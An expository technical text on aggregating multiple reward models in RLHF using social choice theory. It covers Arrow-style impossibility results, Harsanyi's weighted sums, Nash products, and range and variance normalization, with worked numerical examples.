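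In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out that one can also read the social choice framework as multi-objective decision theory, so its numbers don't have to measure anyone's welfare. Reward models can therefore take the place of people, and the responses to one prompt can take the place of alternatives. Model k gives response y the score rₖ(y), and the score vector r(y) lists all n models' scores for y. The rule F takes a profile r = (r₁, …, rₙ) and returns a ranking F(r) of the responses, with ties allowed.

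The impossibility theorem uses four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: F returns a complete and transitive ranking for every possible profile.
- Pareto: if rₖ(y) > rₖ(z) for every k, then y ranks above z. If rₖ(y) = rₖ(z) for every k, then y and z tie (Pareto indifference).
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if r(y) = r′(y) and r(z) = r′(z), then F(r) and F(r′) rank y and z the same way.
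- Invariance: if r′ₖ = aₖ · rₖ + bₖ with aₖ > 0 for every k, then F(r′) = F(r).

Invariance is the unit test, with bₖ as the prompt's constant Cₖ(x). Unrestricted domain suits a developer who has to fix the rule before the policy writes its responses, and so can't foresee their scores. Pareto indifference prevents anything the reward models don't measure from affecting the ranking, so a developer who dislikes long answers has to make length a reward of its own. Independence means that the order of two responses depends only on their own scores, whatever else the policy sampled. This lets the developer score a response once and reuse the result, but z-scores, range scores and rank sums all violate independence.

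### Reducing the rule to score vectors

Unrestricted domain, Pareto indifference and independence together imply what economists call welfarism, provided there are at least three alternatives (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*). Welfarism means that a single ordering of score vectors determines all the rankings that the rule produces. Under any profile, the rule ranks y against z by comparing r(y) with r(z) in that ordering.

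An example shows why. Suppose that under one profile y scores (4, 1), z scores (3, 2), and the rule ranks y above z. Under a second profile, a different response w scores (4, 1) and z again scores (3, 2). By unrestricted domain, the rule also covers a third profile, in which y and w both score (4, 1) and z scores (3, 2). By independence, y ranks above z in the third profile. By Pareto indifference, w ties with y there, so w also ranks above z. By independence again, w ranks above z in the second profile. The same steps can replace z with another response, so the ranking depends only on the two score vectors.

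### Why one model decides

Arrow proved his theorem for rankings. Sen showed that it still holds for interval scales, which also carry information about the sizes of gaps.

A gap on an interval scale has a size only relative to another gap. Under reward 2 in the running example, C scores 2.60 above B and B scores 0.12 above D, so the first gap is about 22 times the second. Changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't change that ratio, but computing it requires all three responses. Under independence, the comparison of B with C cannot depend on D, and without D the gap between B and C can be any positive number, depending on the unit.

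Changing a model's zero and unit can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order. Blackorby and Bossert use this to prove that any welfarist rule that passes the unit test also passes the order test, so Arrow's conclusion applies to it.

Morreau and Weymark (2016) sketch the rest of the argument in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* by examining how changes of scale affect the contours that join equally ranked points. In the running example, B, C and D all score lower than A on reward 1 and higher on reward 2. Stretching distances from A by a factor of 8.5 on reward 1 and 14 on reward 2 leaves A's scores in place and moves B's onto C's. The rule must therefore rank B against A the same way it ranks C against A, even though B scores only 0.4 lower than A on reward 1 and 0.2 higher on reward 2, while C scores 3.4 lower and 2.8 higher.

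As with ordinal scales, the rule must then follow the same model in every disagreement. The five responses therefore have only two possible rankings, model 1's (A, B, D, C, E) and model 2's (C, B, D, A, E), and B can't win because it is second in both.

Blackorby and Bossert report that, for any number of models, a single model determines the whole ranking if the rule also satisfies continuity, meaning that small changes in scores don't change the ranking abruptly. No rule that treats the models alike meets the other conditions, even without continuity.

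In social choice theory, a dictator is an individual whose strict preferences always determine the group's. Dictatorship is unjust among people, but reward models have no interests of their own, so a developer might deliberately rank responses by a harmlessness model's scores and use a helpfulness model only to break ties. However, scores with many decimal places almost never tie, so the helpfulness model would have almost no effect, which defeats the purpose of using several models.

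### What comparability buys

Blackorby and Bossert conclude that reasonable rules need comparisons between individuals. In this framework, models can be compared when the allowed changes of scale must be the same for all of them in some respect. A rule then has to give the same result under fewer changes, so more rules are possible.

| What the models share | Allowed change | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
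| Nothing | aₖ · rₖ + bₖ | One model decides |
| A unit | a · rₖ + bₖ | Sum |
| An ordinal scale | Φ(rₖ), with the same increasing Φ | Minimum, median, maximum or another fixed position |
| An interval scale | a · rₖ + b | Sum or leximin |
| A difference scale | rₖ + b | −(e^(−γr₁) + … + e^(−γrₙ)) with γ > 0, or the sum |

Except for the one in the first row, these results assume that the rule treats the models alike. Each also needs a Pareto condition, and some need further conditions.

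When reward models share a unit but have separate zeros, the combined ranking follows the sum of their scores. Morreau and Weymark credit this result to a 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers. To prove it for two models, take the score vectors (4, 1) and (3, 2), which have the same sum. Because the zeros are arbitrary, subtracting 3 from all of model 1's scores and 1 from all of model 2's leaves the ranking unchanged and turns the vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rule that treats the models alike must rank these equally, so (4, 1) and (3, 2) tie as well. A similar subtraction works for any two vectors with equal sums. If one vector has a lower sum, raising both its scores equally until the sums match produces a vector that ranks above it and ties with the other, so the vector with the higher sum ranks higher.

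In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) objects that treating (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike nearly assumes the conclusion. If only gaps are comparable, swapping two individuals' levels has no meaning. The proof instead needs the principle that equal gains count equally whoever receives them, and Nebel shows that this principle and a Pareto condition already yield the sum, with no invariance axiom. The objection matters for rewards because helpfulness and harmlessness models can both give scores in logits even if a logit of one isn't worth a logit of the other. Sums with unequal weights also give the same ranking after every change allowed in the second row, so a shared unit makes the weights pure numbers but doesn't make them equal.

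If the rewards share only an ordinal scale and the rule must also be continuous, the only options are order statistics, such as the minimum. Each of these rules ignores improvements at every other position in the sorted list of scores. Leximin avoids this by comparing the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if those tie, and so on, but it isn't continuous.

When at least three models share an interval scale, we can compare both their score levels and the gaps between scores. Blackorby and Bossert show that leximin and the sum (with some freedom in breaking ties) are then the only possible rules if the rule must also prefer a response that scores higher on some model and lower on none, ignore models that score both responses equally, and avoid an extreme preference for inequality. Replacing the last condition with continuity leaves only the sum.

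With γ = 1/β, the rule in the last row of the table ranks responses the same way as the cautious ensemble reward that Hahami and colleagues derive, −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)). The theorem therefore gives separate support for their formula, as long as the ensemble's members share both a zero and a unit.

Developers may also combine rewards on different types of scale, such as a pass-or-fail check and a preference score. Khmelnitskaya proved a separate impossibility theorem for dimensions whose scale types differ in this way. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* proposes a way around this theorem for concepts such as democracy and biodiversity. The proposed solution is compatible with many methods of comparison and leaves the choice among them to later work.

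### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved a theorem that derives weighted sums of utilities using lotteries. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function ranks lotteries by their average utility. A policy is a lottery over responses, and reinforcement learning ranks policies by their average reward, apart from the KL penalty, so the theorem carries over easily.

Mongin (1994) states it as follows. Suppose that each individual and a social planner rank lotteries by average utility, and that the planner is indifferent whenever every individual is. Then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. For reward models, the combined reward must be

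R(y) = w₁ · r₁(y) + … + wₙ · rₙ(y) + b.

The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which makes a policy's average combined reward depend only on its averages on the individual rewards. Mixing two policies mixes all these averages, including the combined one, in the same proportion, so the combined average must be a linear function of the individual averages, plus a constant.

The assumption about indifference is stronger for policies than for single responses. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness both run from 0 to 1. One policy gives a fully helpful but harmful answer half the time and a harmless but useless answer the other half. Another always gives an answer that scores 0.5 on both. Both policies average 0.5 on each reward, so they are equally good under Harsanyi's condition. A developer who prefers the second policy must reject that condition, and then has a reason to compute a minimum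 or a product for each response instead of a sum.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Two developers with the same reward models can both satisfy it with different weights, and Pareto indifference alone permits weights of zero or less. The theorem is consistent with the impossibility result because it concerns one fixed list of utility functions, while the impossibility result concerns a rule for all lists. Mongin also studied a version for many lists. According to Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice*, requiring that version to be invariant to rescaling each utility function separately again produces a dictator, and Mongin called comparability between people a "surprise effect" of Harsanyi's theorem. Nebel disagrees in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022). He argues that a weighted sum needs no such comparisons because the weights are constants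 with their own units, like prices.

### Three exits

One way to avoid the impossibility is to assume that the rewards share a common unit, which weakens the invariance condition. The developer then needs to justify the exchange rate between rewards, for example with people's overall judgements of responses that vary in several qualities.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to drop independence, so that the ranking of two responses can depend on a third. Ratios of score gaps then become usable. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them, drops independence, as does the Borda count. d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that comparisons between people can then emerge as a by-product of a voting procedure, but they doubt that the resulting ranking is adequate for judging what is good for a society.

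The remaining way around these impossibility results is to fix a reference point and multiply the gains over it, as in Nash's bargaining solution. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) places this product in a wider family of means. For positive values v₁, …, vₙ, each mean has the form (average of vₖ^α)^(1/α). The family includes the ordinary average at α = 1, the geometric mean in the limit as α approaches 0, and the minimum in the limit as α approaches −∞. Only the geometric mean always makes the same choice when each party's values are rescaled separately, and only the ordinary average does so when a different constant is added to each party's values, so no member of the family has both properties.

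### Nash products in multi-party RLHF

Zhong and colleagues study RLHF with several parties, each with its own comparisons and its own Bradley-Terry reward. In their opening example, half the population gives responses X, Z and Y rewards of 1, 1 − ε and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1 − ε and 1. If a developer pools the votes, every pair of responses splits evenly and a single reward model scores all three the same. Separate reward models can show that Z is a good compromise.

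The first version of the method sets each party's zero at the lowest reward that party gives to any response to the prompt, then scores each response by multiplying the parties' gains over their zeros. With ε = 0.2, Z scores 0.64, and X and Y score zero. Multiplying the first party's rewards by ten raises Z's score to 6.4 and leaves the others at zero, so Z still wins. Under the plain sum, the same change makes X the winner, with 10 against 8.8 for Z.

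This version avoids the impossibility result in two ways at once, since its reference point comes from the other responses. In the running example, E sets the zero for both rewards and B wins. Adding a response that scores 0 on reward 1 and −3 on reward 2 would make A win, even though A's and B's scores would stay the same. A language model's possible responses include every string of text, so the worst one may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Zhong and colleagues mention the reward of a reference policy as an alternative zero, which a developer could estimate from ordinary samples.

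The revised version, titled *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, sets the zero point of the rewards by convention. Each party's reward is a linear function of features of the response plus a constant C₀, which is the same for all parties and large enough to keep every reward positive. Comparisons cannot determine C₀, and Zhong and colleagues state that different values may lead to different best policies and that all their guarantees depend on the chosen value. Their main guarantee is that, with n comparisons from each party, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This guarantee covers errors in estimating the rewards and gives no reason to prefer one C₀ to another.

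Adding C₀ to both rewards in the running example shows how much can depend on it. The product for a response becomes

(r₁ + C₀)(r₂ + C₀) = C₀² + C₀ · (r₁ + r₂) + r₁ · r₂.

B wins when C₀ is zero, but A wins once C₀ exceeds 1.2. As C₀ grows, the middle term dominates the differences between responses, and the product ranks them like the plain sum. The condition on C₀ favors this outcome because it requires the constant to exceed a bound on the size of the linear part. With rewards as large as 4, C₀ would have to be above 4, which is well above 1.2, so A would win. A fixed constant also brings back the dependence on units, since doubling a party's linear part without doubling C₀ no longer multiplies all its rewards by the same factor.

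Zhong and colleagues also propose a method for preferences that no reward function can represent, such as cycles. For each pair of responses, they average the margins by which the parties prefer one to the other, then look for a von Neumann winner, a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average. When two parties have Bradley-Terry rewards, the method agrees with the sum of those rewards, because the symmetry of the sigmoid function makes σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) exceed 1 exactly when d₁ + d₂ is positive. The method therefore picks A in the running example and depends on units in the same way as the raw sum.

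### Real changes and changes of unit

The impossibility argument treats every rescaling of the scores as only a change of unit. Sen noticed in 1977 that doubling everyone's utility can also represent a real gain in well-being, and that the invariance axioms treat both cases the same way. Morreau and Weymark develop this into an objection to the argument.

In their example, two people have well-being (40, 70) under x and (50, 50) under y. Society ranks alternatives by total well-being if everyone reaches a minimum acceptable level, here 25, and otherwise by the well-being of the worse-off person. Everyone reaches the minimum, so x wins by 110 to 100. If everyone's well-being actually halves, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), one person falls below the minimum under x, so y wins. If the unit of measurement then halves too, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), and the minimum becomes 50. Nobody's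 actual well-being has changed in this last step, so y should still win. But independence requires x to win, because the numbers are the same as at the start.

Their remedy is to record the scales along with the scores. Independence then applies only to profiles on the same scales, and invariance applies only when the scales change but the facts stay the same. A society may choose any sensible ordering of score vectors for one set of scales, and invariance then determines the equivalent ordering for every other set. Arrow's conclusion no longer follows, even if each person's well-being is measured only on its own ordinal scale.

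Nebel reaches a similar result by replacing the numbers with the levels of well-being they stand for. One rule in *Ethics without numbers* divides each person's gain or loss by an interval of well-being fixed for that person, then adds the ratios. The rule isn't dictatorial and never compares one person's well-being with another's. It violates the invariance axiom, but Nebel argues that uniformly stretching a person's well-being is a real change, which a rule may take into account.

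A developer could normalize each reward model by dividing its scores by the gap between its scores for two fixed calibration responses. If retraining on more consistent annotators doubles every harmlessness score, the gap also doubles and the ranking stays the same. If the policy instead begins to write responses that differ twice as much in harmlessness, the gap stays the same and harmlessness has more influence on the ranking. The policy's responses have the same raw scores in both cases, so a rule limited to those scores, as in the impossibility argument, can't distinguish the two. The lack of a common unit therefore forces one model to decide the ranking only if the rule also has no fixed standard, such as the calibration responses.

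Nebel considers the reply that invariance must hold because, if nobody could tell a profile from its rescaled counterpart, nobody could know the correct ranking. Nebel sees no reason why the correct ranking must be knowable, and so doesn't find this decisive, but grants that theories without special intervals are simpler. The reply is stronger for a developer, who needs numbers to train on. Because Bradley-Terry scores mix quality with annotators' consistency, a developer without calibration responses or some other outside standard can't apply Nebel's rule.

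Even with calibration responses, the winner can depend on which responses the developer chooses for calibration. If the developer uses A and E in the running example, reward 1 is divided by 4.0 and reward 2 by 1.20, and C wins with 3.48 against 2.07 for B and 2.00 for A. If the developer uses C and E instead, the divisors are 0.6 and 4.00, and A wins with 6.97 against 6.35 for B and 2.00 for C.

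## The arguments for range and variance normalization

Harsanyi's theorem implies that the combined reward is a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. A developer with no view about how much each reward should count can derive the weights from the scores by dividing each model's scores by their range or standard deviation over the comparison set. The ranking of two responses then depends on the other responses in the set, so the impossibility theorem doesn't rule out these methods.

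Range and variance normalization pick different responses in the running example. Both rewards run from 0 to 4, so range normalization divides both by 4 and picks A, as the raw sum does, with scores of 1.30 for A, 1.25 for B and 1.15 for C. Reward 1's standard deviation is 27% larger than reward 2's, so variance normalization increases reward 2's weight relative to reward 1's by 27%. This puts C ahead, with 0.82 against 0.72 for A.

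### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism ranks alternatives, and lotteries over them, by the sum of people's utilities, with each person's scaled to run from 0 to 1. Arrow conceded that any rule that compares strengths of preference between people must violate independence, so Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weaken independence, chiefly by letting the social ranking respond to the intensity of preferences. They keep a condition on redundant alternatives, which are those that everyone finds equivalent to the same lottery over the others. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with anonymity, a weak monotonicity condition and continuity. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, extends the approach to people who disagree about probabilities by averaging their beliefs and adding utilities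 with equal ranges.

The continuity condition has to be intricate because relative utilitarianism's own ranking can change abruptly. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives an example with three alternatives. One person values them at 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.5 · (1 − ε) and 1. The sums are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1, so the second alternative wins for every positive ε, however small, but all three tie when ε is zero. If two reward models were nearly exact opposites, equally small differences would decide the outcome.

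Börgers and Choo also offer a simpler derivation. They imagine a social planner who raises one person's chance of getting their best alternative instead of their worst, at the cost of lowering another person's chance in the same way. The rate at which the planner accepts this trade reveals the ratio of the two people's weights. Three axioms, added to a Pareto condition, force the rate to be one to one:

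- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. This rules out "minority protection", which would give extra weight to someone whose preferences differ from everybody else's.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same when one person changes their mind about a redundant alternative and it remains redundant. This rules out "paternalism", which would give someone less weight for having bad taste.
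- Anonymity: if people exchange preferences, they exchange weights. This rules out favourites.

The proof begins with Harsanyi's weighted sum of 0-to-1 utilities, in which each weight may depend on everyone's preferences. By separability, the ratio of two people's weights does not depend on a third person's preferences. With three people, the ratios of weights 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 multiply to 1, so if only person 2's preferences change, the 1-to-2 and 2-to-3 ratios must change by offsetting factors. Person 3's preferences do not affect the first factor and person 1's do not affect the second, so the size of the change depends only on person 2's preferences. Each person's weight is therefore a function of their own preferences. Invariance makes that function constant, because any 0-to-1 utility function can be turned into any other by changing the utility of one alternative at a time,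 with each change leaving another alternative at 0 and another at 1. Anonymity then makes the constants equal.

Variance normalization violates invariance. Suppose a reward model scores three responses 0, 0.5 and 1, while every other model gives all three the same score. If the middle score falls to 0.1, the range is still 1, but the standard deviation rises by 10%, so variance normalization gives the model less weight. This is a fault only if the spacing between the extremes should not matter, which the invariance axiom assumes.

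The theorem needs at least three people, so it does not cover a combination of just two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Börgers and Choo construct a suitable set of preferences only when there are more than six times as many alternatives as people. They also present their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, and leave open whether anyone should choose that way.

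Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add a single axiom to Harsanyi's, and their result holds for two people. They measure how strongly a person prefers p to q by finding what increase in the chance of getting their best alternative instead of their worst would be worth as much to them as moving from q to p. This increase equals the difference between p and q in 0-to-1 utility. Their impartiality axiom says that if only two people care about the choice between p and q, and they have opposite preferences of equal strength, society must be indifferent. If d is the common strength, the weighted sum gives w₁ · d − w₂ · d = 0, so the weights are equal.

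The proof is short because the measure of strength already contains the 0-to-1 scale. Karni and Weymark say that choosing this measure is a normative judgement, and they call their own arguments for it contentious. The measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. If strength of preference were measured in standard deviations instead, the same equation would yield variance normalization. For reward models, the axiom amounts to assuming that going from the worst response to the best matters as much on a style reward as on a harmlessness reward, which rules out giving either reward priority.

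Both this theorem and Börgers and Choo's assume that each person cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent. That is impossible if two people have identical or exactly opposite preferences, and it requires more alternatives than people. A developer with eight reward models and four sampled responses per prompt can't appeal to either theorem.

### Which responses set the range

Relative utilitarianism needs a list of alternatives from which to take each person's best and worst. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) uses an example from David Pearce to show how much the result depends on that list. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. If the list contains only x and y, every child's utilities are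 0 and 1, and x wins by four to one. If the list also includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies, death has utility 0 for every child, the extra toy adds almost nothing to the other four children's utilities, and y wins.

Peitler and Schlag trace the two lists to two of Arrow's assumptions. The first is independence in its original form, under which preferences about alternatives outside the menu (the set on offer) don't influence the choice. The second, which Arrow left unstated, is that the ranking of two alternatives stays the same when the menu changes. Weakening the second leads to normalizing over the current menu, and weakening independence leads to normalizing over all possible alternatives. In both cases, an alternative still has no influence if each person finds it equivalent to some mixture of the others.

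In the running example, D is such an alternative because its scores lie between those of other responses on both rewards. Removing D therefore leaves the other responses' range scores unchanged, but under variance normalization it puts A ahead of C, 0.794 to 0.791.

E is the worst response under both rewards, so no sensible rule would pick it, but it sets the bottom of both ranges. Without E, A has the highest score on reward 1 and the lowest on reward 2, and C has the reverse, so they tie at 1.00 under range normalization. Variance normalization picked C when E was included, but without E it picks A, which scores 0.16 to C's 0.02.

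According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow had already noticed that adding or deleting dominated alternatives can affect relative utilitarianism. The paper's measure takes each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the alternatives that cannot be improved on for one person without loss to another, so dominated responses like E have no influence. With two rewards, however, the response at each end of the frontier is best on one reward and worst on the other, so the two always tie with a total score of 1. A compromise wins only if its two range scores add up to more than 1, and B's add up to 0.95.

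Karni and Weymark concede the opposite case, where adding an alternative that one person likes best makes that person's other preferences count for less and reverses a social ranking. A sixth response that scores 8 on reward 1 and 0 on reward 2 would double the range of reward 1. Differences between the original five responses on reward 1 would then count for half as much, and C would win with 1.08, against 1.00 for the new response and 0.80 for A. A single response that exploits a flaw in a reward model could change the ranking in this way.

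### Equal say as distance from indifference

The main argument for variance normalization comes from philosophers who study moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to weight each theory's score for an option by your credence in that theory, then choose the option with the highest total, called its expected choice-worthiness. As with reward models, the scores from different theories have no common unit.

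In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) look for a common scale that gives theories with equal credence equal influence over decisions, which they call "equal say". They motivate the idea with total utilitarianism, which values total well-being, and average utilitarianism, which values average well-being. If we assume that the two theories agree about the value of changes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism decides nearly every real choice, because its stakes grow with the population. Assuming instead that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people lets average utilitarianism decide nearly every real choice. The choice of calibration responses had the same effect in the running example.

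To define equal say, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues represent each theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that give every option the same score are indifferent, and their points form a line. A theory whose point is close to this line has little effect on the weighted sum, so its distance from the line can measure its say.

With ordinary Euclidean distance, the squared distance from scores r₁, …, rₙ to the point (a, …, a) is

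(r₁ − a)² + … + (rₙ − a)².

The distance is smallest when a is the mean, and it is then √n times the standard deviation. Since n is the same for every theory, equal distance means equal variance. If distance is instead the largest single gap |rᵢ − a|, it is smallest when a is halfway between the lowest and highest scores, and it is then half the range. If distance is the sum of the gaps |rᵢ − a|, it is smallest when a is the median, and equal distance means equal mean absolute deviation from the median.

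The result therefore depends on the choice of distance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour Euclidean distance because it is the only one in this family that treats all directions alike, but they grant that it isn't obviously correct and that others might prefer a different distance on grounds of mathematical taste. The argument also gives every option equal weight, which matters when the options are samples from a policy.

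The table applies these measures of spread, and three others from the same literature, to the running example. The weight is for reward 2 relative to reward 1, and C beats A when this weight exceeds 1.214.

| Spread made equal | Weight | Choice | Weight without E | Choice without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | A | 1.21 | A and C tie |
| Standard deviation | 1.27 | C | 1.15 | A |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 1.67 | C | 1.23 | C |
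| Mean absolute difference between two responses | 1.34 | C | 1.22 | C |
| Highest score minus mean | 0.69 | A | 0.54 | A |
| Mean minus lowest score | 1.47 | C | 2.99 | C |

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned the last two measures to show that range normalization has equally plausible rivals. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both measures because they treat a theory and its mirror image differently. Suppose one theory scores nine options at 0 and a tenth at −9, and another scores nine at 0 and the tenth at +9. The two theories differ only in sign, so an even-handed rule should give a one-point difference the same weight in both. But the highest score exceeds the mean by 0.9 in the first theory and 8.1 in the second, so dividing by that distance gives the first theory nine times the weight.

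### Two-level and outlier scores

Range normalization treats a theory and its mirror image alike, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue against it with different cases. A "bipolar" theory puts nearly all options at one of two levels. For example, it might forbid every violation of rights and be almost indifferent otherwise. Under an "outlier" theory, most options are similar in value but a few are extremely good or bad. Range normalization depends only on the highest and lowest values, so it gives both theories the same range. The difference in value between a typical pair of options is then far larger under the bipolar theory.

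In one example, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalization makes lying as bad under the absolutist theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is under utilitarianism. Saving a family makes only a minute fraction of that difference, so Sophie must tell the truth. She would have to even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

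Reward models can have different standard deviations even after range normalization. For scores with a range of 1, the standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when half the scores are 0 and half are 1. When one of n scores is 0, one is 1 and the rest are 0.5, it is 1/√(2n). If a model's influence is proportional to its standard deviation, a model that scores responses the first way has √(n/2) times as much influence as one that scores them the second way, which is twice as much with eight responses and about seven times as much with a hundred. A pass-or-fail check could have this kind of advantage over a graded preference score.

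When a score has only two levels, variance normalization puts them further apart the rarer one of them is. If half of a hundred responses fail a check, the difference between passing and failing becomes 2 standard deviations. If only one response fails, it becomes about 10. Developers may welcome the larger difference for a rare but dangerous fault, and less so for a rare formatting error, but the rule treats both the same way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it unclear whether variance, mean absolute difference or deviation from the median gives the most intuitive results, and they draw a further argument from voting theory rather than relying on examples.

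### Equal say as voting power

A voter's power is the probability of casting the decisive vote if all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues adapt this by giving a theory a very small extra share of credence, p, and asking how likely that extra credence is to change the decision.

Suppose theory T scores option Y above option X, but the other theories together put X ahead by a small margin. The extra credence p in T reverses the order if p · (T(Y) − T(X)) is roughly larger than the margin. If all small margins are about equally likely, the probability of a reversal is proportional to T(Y) − T(X). Averaged over pairs of options, a theory's power is therefore proportional to the mean absolute difference between its scores for two options, so theories have equal power in this sense only if their mean absolute differences are equal.

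This counts every reversal equally, even though some matter much more to a theory's aims than others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to weight each reversal by how much it improves the decision according to the theory. The improvement is again T(Y) − T(X), so the average now involves squared differences. The mean squared difference between two scores drawn independently is twice the variance, so equal impact-weighted power requires equal variances. The answer is unique because the calculation measures improvements on the same normalized scale used to make the decision.

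They conclude that variance normalization is the best statistical method because the distance and voting-power arguments both support it, each in what they consider its most natural form. Only the distance argument supports range normalization, and only the voting-power argument supports mean absolute difference. The voting-power argument also depends on ignorance about the rest of the sum, in that every option must be equally likely to lead before the theory's small share is added.

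That assumption is doubtful for reward models, whose scores often correlate. If a developer combines five near-copies of a style reward with one accuracy reward and gives all six the same variance, the five copies rise and fall together, and accuracy has little influence on the sum. Under moral uncertainty, theories share a fixed total of credence, so five versions of a theory need not receive more total weight than one. Rewards have no credences, so the developer has to decide which of them count as separate.

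### One decision at a time, or all of them together

A normalization can use the options in one decision or in all the decisions someone might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues follow Sen in calling these versions narrow and broad. Normalizing rewards separately for each prompt, as many training methods do, is narrow. The broad version Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer computes the range or variance within each set of options, averages it over all the sets the decision-maker might face, and uses that average in every decision.

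They prove that every narrow method can recommend options in a cycle. In their example, a person has credence 0.4 in theory R and 0.3 in each of S and T. The theories score options X, Y and Z as follows:

| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options, any narrow method rescales every theory to the same gap between them, so the decision reduces to a vote weighted by credence. Theories R and T favour Y over X, so Y wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Theories R and S favour Z over Y, so Z wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Theories S and T favour X over Z, so X wins by 0.6 to 0.4. These choices form a cycle. If a fixed scale covers all three options, the totals are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, and Z still beats X when those two are the only options.

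Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the cycle counts against narrow methods, but perhaps not decisively. Their more important objection is that narrow methods erase differences in stakes. Choosing between a lie and the truth may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow method gives every theory the same spread in every decision.

Suppose a developer trains on two equally common prompts, each with two responses, Y and Z. On both prompts, the helpfulness model scores Y higher than Z by 1. The harmlessness model scores Z higher than Y by 6 on one prompt, where Y contains dangerous instructions, and by 0.02 on the other, where both responses are innocuous. Narrow normalization makes all these gaps the same size, so Y and Z tie on both prompts. Broad range normalization divides each model's scores by its average gap, which is 3.01 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness.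 On the dangerous prompt, Z then leads by 1.99 on harmlessness and trails by 1 on helpfulness, so Z wins. On the innocuous prompt, the harmlessness gap shrinks to less than 0.01, so Y wins.

Broad normalization in this form also avoids the problem with dataset-wide standardization, because it measures spread only within prompts. Sepielli's suggestion to use one scale for all conceivable options wouldn't avoid that problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject his suggestion for a related reason: on many moral views, an option's score may depend on which other options are available.

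The broad version needs a probability for each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the beliefs held before any evidence, so that the scale doesn't shift as the person learns. They admit that people rarely know where an option lies among all possible options, but reply that they are describing which choices are correct, not how to make them. Developers are in a better position, since they can sample prompts and measure. But the weights then depend on the mix of prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred were of the dangerous kind, the average harmlessness gap would fall to 0.08, and harmlessness would lead by 75 on that prompt instead of 1.99.

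If a developer computes the averages once and keeps them fixed, they serve as an external standard, much like a pair of calibration responses. The ranking of two responses then no longer depends on what else the policy sampled. If the developer keeps recomputing the averages from the policy's latest responses, the rate at which one reward trades off against another changes during training.

### Copies and irrelevant details

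Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these questions with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, judges variance less favourably in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. The post compares range, variance, mean absolute difference and the two methods based on the distance between the mean and an extreme. None of them satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Armstrong finds no method clearly superior in every way, but concludes that range, the crudest, has the best formal properties.

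Only range normalization is unaffected by duplicate options. Duplicating an option doesn't change the highest and lowest scores, but it can change the mean, the variance and the average difference. In the running example, suppose that the policy samples C twice. The standard deviation of reward 2 rises from 1.31 to 1.50, while that of reward 1 hardly changes. Variance normalization then switches from picking C to picking A, which scores 0.67 against 0.48 for C.

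This is a problem if the comparison set is meant to list distinct possibilities. It is less of a problem if the set represents the policy's behaviour, because a response that appears twice is then evidence that the policy is more likely to produce it, and a measure of spread over that behaviour should take probability into account.

Armstrong's other complaint is that variance and mean absolute difference react to details that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal. The post normalizes over policies, which choose one option in every situation, and measures the spread of their average scores. If a policy picks its responses to different prompts independently and at random, the variance of its average score is the sum over prompts of

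(probability of the prompt)² × (variance of the scores on that prompt).

With two equally likely prompts and a variance of 1 on each, this is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Splitting one prompt into two equally likely versions that differ only in today's date reduces the total to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, although nothing relevant has changed. A reward that varied only on the unsplit prompt would keep its variance of 1/4, so the relative weights of the two rewards would change.

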